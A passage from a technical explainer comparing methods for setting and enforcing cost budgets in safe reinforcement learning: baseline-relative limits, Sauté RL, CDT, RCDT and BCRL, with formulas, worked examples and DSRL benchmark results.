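A poor baseline also produces a loose budget, so a designer could loosen the limit just by training the baseline badly. On CarPush2, a budget of half of SAC's cost would allow about 122 unsafe steps, although people completed the task with none. On CarButton1, half the baseline's cost is 150 with SAC as the baseline and 230 with the worse of two versions of PPO.

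The method is easier to defend when the baseline is a practice that people already accept. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) used about two years of recorded traffic to train policies to steer ships through the Singapore Strait. A ship incurs a cost of 1 on each step that brings it within 555 metres of another vessel. Human captains were this close on 30% of steps in the recorded voyages, so a designer could require a policy to stay at or below that rate. The paper's own method produced a policy that was this close on 26% of steps and reached its destination in 88% of episodes. Another method reduced the rate to 11%, but its policy never reached the destination.

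Even here, the baseline depends on the sample. The captains' 30% comes from the most congested fifth of scenarios, and using it as the limit in quiet waters would allow far more close encounters than captains have there. The baseline also includes whatever risks the captains were taking, so it can show that a new system is no worse than the old one, but not that the old one was safe enough.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

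Even with a better-chosen budget, a policy trained for that budget alone has to be retrained if the designer changes it, for example from 25 to 10. A budget-conditioned policy takes the budget as an input, so one training run can replace the sweeps over fixed budgets described in the previous section.

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) enforces a hard limit by adding the remaining budget to the state. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that training it requires live interaction to track how much of the budget the agent has used.

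A designer can change the budget by starting the count at 10 instead of 25, but whether the agent then behaves sensibly depends on its training. An agent that always began with 25 has seen a remaining budget of 10 mostly late in episodes or after many violations, and perhaps never at the starting position. Training with varied initial budgets would fill this gap. Even an agent that observes its remaining budget may exceed it. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1, a method of this type did not keep the worst tenth of episodes within budget.

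### Sequence models with a cost target

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded episodes without new interaction. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), an offline method that treats control as sequence prediction. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action from recent states, recent actions, and the reward and cost still to come in the episode.

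In training, the return and cost still to come at each step are known, because the episode has already happened. If a recorded robot had 18 violations after step 200, the model learns to link that number to the action the robot took at step 200. In use, the designer enters a target return and a target cost, say 25. After each step, the software subtracts from these targets the reward and cost the robot received. The cost target is an undiscounted sum, so it needs no κ.

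The weakness of this approach is that the model learns to match the target, but a budget is only an upper limit. With a target of 25, a model that imitates its data well will tend to commit about 25 violations, even if another policy could earn the same return with 5. The requested combination of high return and low cost may also be rare in the data.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the gap between the targets and the actual averages:

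gap ≤ Kε(1/α + 2)T²

K is a constant, and α is a lower limit on the probability that an episode in the data achieves exactly the requested return and cost from a given start. ε is the largest probability that a step in the nearly deterministic environment deviates from its usual outcome. If α falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bracket grows from 12 to 1,002, making the bound about 84 times looser. Doubling the episode length makes it four times looser. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly. As printed, the cost inequality limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above the target.

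Bai and colleagues propose RCDT to improve on CDT. During training, RCDT gives more weight to recorded episodes with high return and low cost, uses a reward critic to favour actions with better long-term results, and penalises predicted cost. The penalty's weight rises when predicted cost is above a reference level and falls when it is below.

The designer can still change the cost target after training. But the reference level is fixed for each dataset, so training with RCDT still depends partly on a budget. The algorithm compares this level with a critic's prediction. If the critic predicts discounted cost, the designer still has to convert the reference level to discounted units, though this step is easier to miss.

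### BCRL: a budget recomputed at every step

Brahmanage and Kumar's algorithm, BCRL, also learns from recorded data, but it treats the budget as a ceiling. It first ignores the reward and learns Q*(s, a), the lowest discounted future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. An action is allowed under a discounted budget h if

Q*(s, a) ≤ h

The second stage trains a policy to maximise reward from the state and h. For each recorded action, the algorithm draws a random budget between Q*(s, a) and the largest possible discounted cost. Each recorded step can therefore serve as an example for many budgets, and the policy learns from actions that were within the budget it is given.

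The budget must also change as the episode proceeds. In a deterministic environment, the exact rule is

h_new = (h − c)/γ

The division by γ is necessary because discounting restarts at the next step. In a random environment, this rule can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose the budget h is 2.5 and there is no discounting. An action has zero cost and leads with equal probability to one of two states, where the lowest achievable costs are 1 and 3. The average is 2, so the action is allowed. The budget is still 2.5 afterwards, so if the agent reaches the second state, every action exceeds it.

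BCRL's alternative carries over the slack, the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest achievable cost:

h_new = V*(s_new) + (h − Q*(s, a))/γ

V* is the lowest achievable cost from the new state. In the example the slack is 0.5, so the new budget is 1.5 in the first state and 3.5 in the second, which averages 2.5. The agent always has an allowed action. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to allowed actions meets the discounted limit on average, if the limit is achievable. An unlucky episode gets a larger budget than it started with, so the guarantee doesn't cover single episodes.

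Both update rules have the loophole described in the section on discounting. Under the exact rule with γ = 0.99, if h starts at 2.5 and the robot stays safe, h grows by about 1% per step and reaches 100 after 367 steps. With an indicator cost, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so from then on the budget allows the robot to be unsafe at every step.

When running the trained policy, BCRL therefore uses a different rule, an idea that Brahmanage and Kumar credit to an earlier algorithm called CAPS. At step t, with C_t already spent, it calculates

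h_t = (d − C_t) × (1 − γ^(T−t)) / ((1 − γ)(T − t))

This is the remaining episodic budget multiplied by κ for the remaining steps. Suppose T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and d = 25, and the robot has spent 20 after 600 steps. It has 5 violations left for 400 steps, and κ for 400 steps is 0.2455:

h_600 = 5 × 0.2455 ≈ 1.23

The robot's limit is now about half its starting value of h = 2.5, because the rate its remaining budget allows has dropped from 2.5% to 1.25%. If it had used only 15 of its budget, h would be 2.46, almost the same as at the start. After 367 safe steps, h would be 3.9 instead of 100, which closes the loophole.

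Once the robot's accumulated cost exceeds 25, the formula makes h negative, and the policy was never trained on negative budgets. The proof is for the slack-based update, so it doesn't cover this formula either. Whether BCRL keeps real episodes within an undiscounted budget therefore has to be tested in experiments.

### How closely the policies follow their budgets

Both papers used DSRL, a benchmark of recorded episodes from robot and driving simulators. They tested budgets of 20, 40 and 80 on its SafetyGym tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the others, using the same trained policy for all three budgets. The table gives averages over the tasks that both papers include. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest, and costs are divided by the budget.

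| Tasks | CDT return | CDT cost | RCDT return | RCDT cost | BCRL return | BCRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (17) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| BulletGym (8) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

On these 34 tasks, CDT's average cost was within budget on 23, RCDT's on 29 and BCRL's on all 34. The figures for CDT and RCDT come from Bai and colleagues and those for BCRL from Brahmanage and Kumar, so differences in test procedure may explain small gaps. BCRL also stayed within budget on four Button tasks that were not in the RCDT experiments, but on two of them its return was lower than any in the data.

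RCDT tends to have a higher return and a higher cost than BCRL. On CarCircle2, where a car-like robot drives in circles inside a boundary, RCDT had a return of 0.62 and a cost of 2.46 times the budget, while BCRL had a return of 0.48 and a cost of 0.44 times the budget. A designer with a firm limit would choose BCRL there. On PointGoal1, both were within budget and RCDT had the higher return, 0.68 compared with 0.56.

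These scores are weak evidence that the policies respond to the budget, because they average over three budgets. A policy that ignored its budget and always had a cost of 30 would still count as safe on a SafetyGym task. Its cost would be 1.5 times the tightest budget, 0.75 times the middle one and 0.375 times the loosest, which averages to 0.875. Any constant cost up to about 34 would pass. To find out whether a policy responds to its budget, a researcher has to report results for each budget separately and check that cost falls when the budget does.

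An average cost within budget can also include results far above the budget. On PointButton1, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Because costs can't be negative, at least one of the averaged results must have been more than five times its budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar ran a more direct test in a small grid world with known rules, where they could calculate the best feasible policy exactly. They tried two budgets and varied how often the agent's moves didn't go as intended. A version of BCRL that used these rules met both budgets and earned slightly less than the best policy. The gap closed as the environment became more predictable.

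BCRL depends on a good estimate of the lowest achievable cost. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost critic after 20% of the usual steps, cost rose from 0.50 to 2.79 times the budget on CarCircle1 and from 0.53 to 2.49 times the budget on CarCircle2. They call the effect minor, but that description fits the other four tasks they tested better than these two.

The method also has a setting that controls how strongly the cost critic is biased towards the lowest costs in the data. Brahmanage and Kumar used 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three groups of tasks. On BallRun, increasing the setting from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the budget. So a designer who no longer has to retrain for each budget may still have to tune this setting for each new kind of task.

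### Which changes each method absorbs

Designers don't have to recalculate budgets that are set as shares or relative to a baseline, while budget-conditioned policies reduce the number of training runs needed. The table shows recalculation and training separately.

| Change | Share of time | Fraction of a baseline's cost | CDT and RCDT | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New budget | Retrain | Retrain | Enter a new target | Enter a new d |
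| New episode length | Keep the number, check the policy | Measure the baseline again | Choose a new target with care | Enter a new T |
| New discount factor | Keep the number, retrain | Measure again if cost is discounted, retrain | Keep the target | Retrain |
| New cost definition | Choose a new share, retrain | Measure again, retrain | Relabel the data, retrain | Relabel the data, retrain |

BCRL handles a new episode length most directly. Suppose a policy trained with γ = 0.99 on 1,000-step episodes is then used on 400-step episodes, and the designer keeps the 2.5% rate with an indicator cost. The episodic budget becomes 10, and the policy's starting input is 10 × 0.2455 = 2.46, almost the same as the 2.5 it received before. The policy doesn't need episode length as a separate input, because the formula combines the budget and the remaining time into one number.

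Setting CDT's target cost to 10 may be too strict. If all recorded episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the model learned to associate a starting target of 10 with 10 violations over 1,000 steps. At that rate, it would commit only about 4 violations in the first 400 steps. Leaving the target at 25 could come closer to the intended 10 violations, although the model may not spread them evenly over the episode. The target return has the same problem because it also covers 1,000 steps.

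Any of these methods, including BCRL, can fail when episodes are made much longer. A robot that works for 10,000 steps may drain its battery or reach parts of the arena that no recorded episode covers, and converting the budget doesn't provide data on these situations.

A new cost definition requires retraining because the policy was trained on the old one. If task B's cost changes from an indicator to summed channels, touching a vase inside a hazard costs 2 instead of 1, so BCRL needs a new cost critic and then a new policy trained with that critic. Brahmanage and Kumar report average training times of only 7 to 18 minutes on one graphics card. The recorded data must also be relabelled with the new costs, which the designer can do by adding the hazard and vase costs if they were recorded separately. If the data contain only a 0 or 1 for each step, the designer has to reconstruct the contacts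 from the robot's observations or collect new data.

BCRL can also use a separate budget for each channel. It trains one cost critic per channel and takes the list of remaining budgets as input. The designer can then shift budget from vases to hazards without retraining, which isn't possible with a policy trained on the summed cost. Adding a channel that was missing from training still requires a new critic and a new policy.

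Budgets outside the range of the data are harder to meet than the table suggests. A dataset from careless drivers may contain no episode with fewer than 15 violations. A user can still give CDT a target of 5, but CDT has no example to imitate. BCRL can sometimes do better by combining safe stretches from different episodes, but only if the data contain a safe action wherever the robot needs one.

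A policy may get little training even on budgets inside the training range. BCRL draws its training budgets uniformly up to the largest possible discounted cost, which is 100 for an indicator cost at γ = 0.99. Budgets of 20, 40 and 80 over 1,000 steps correspond to starting inputs of only 2, 4 and 8. When the lowest achievable cost is close to zero, about 92% of the draws are above 8. A designer who cares mainly about strict budgets could draw more of the training budgets from the low end.
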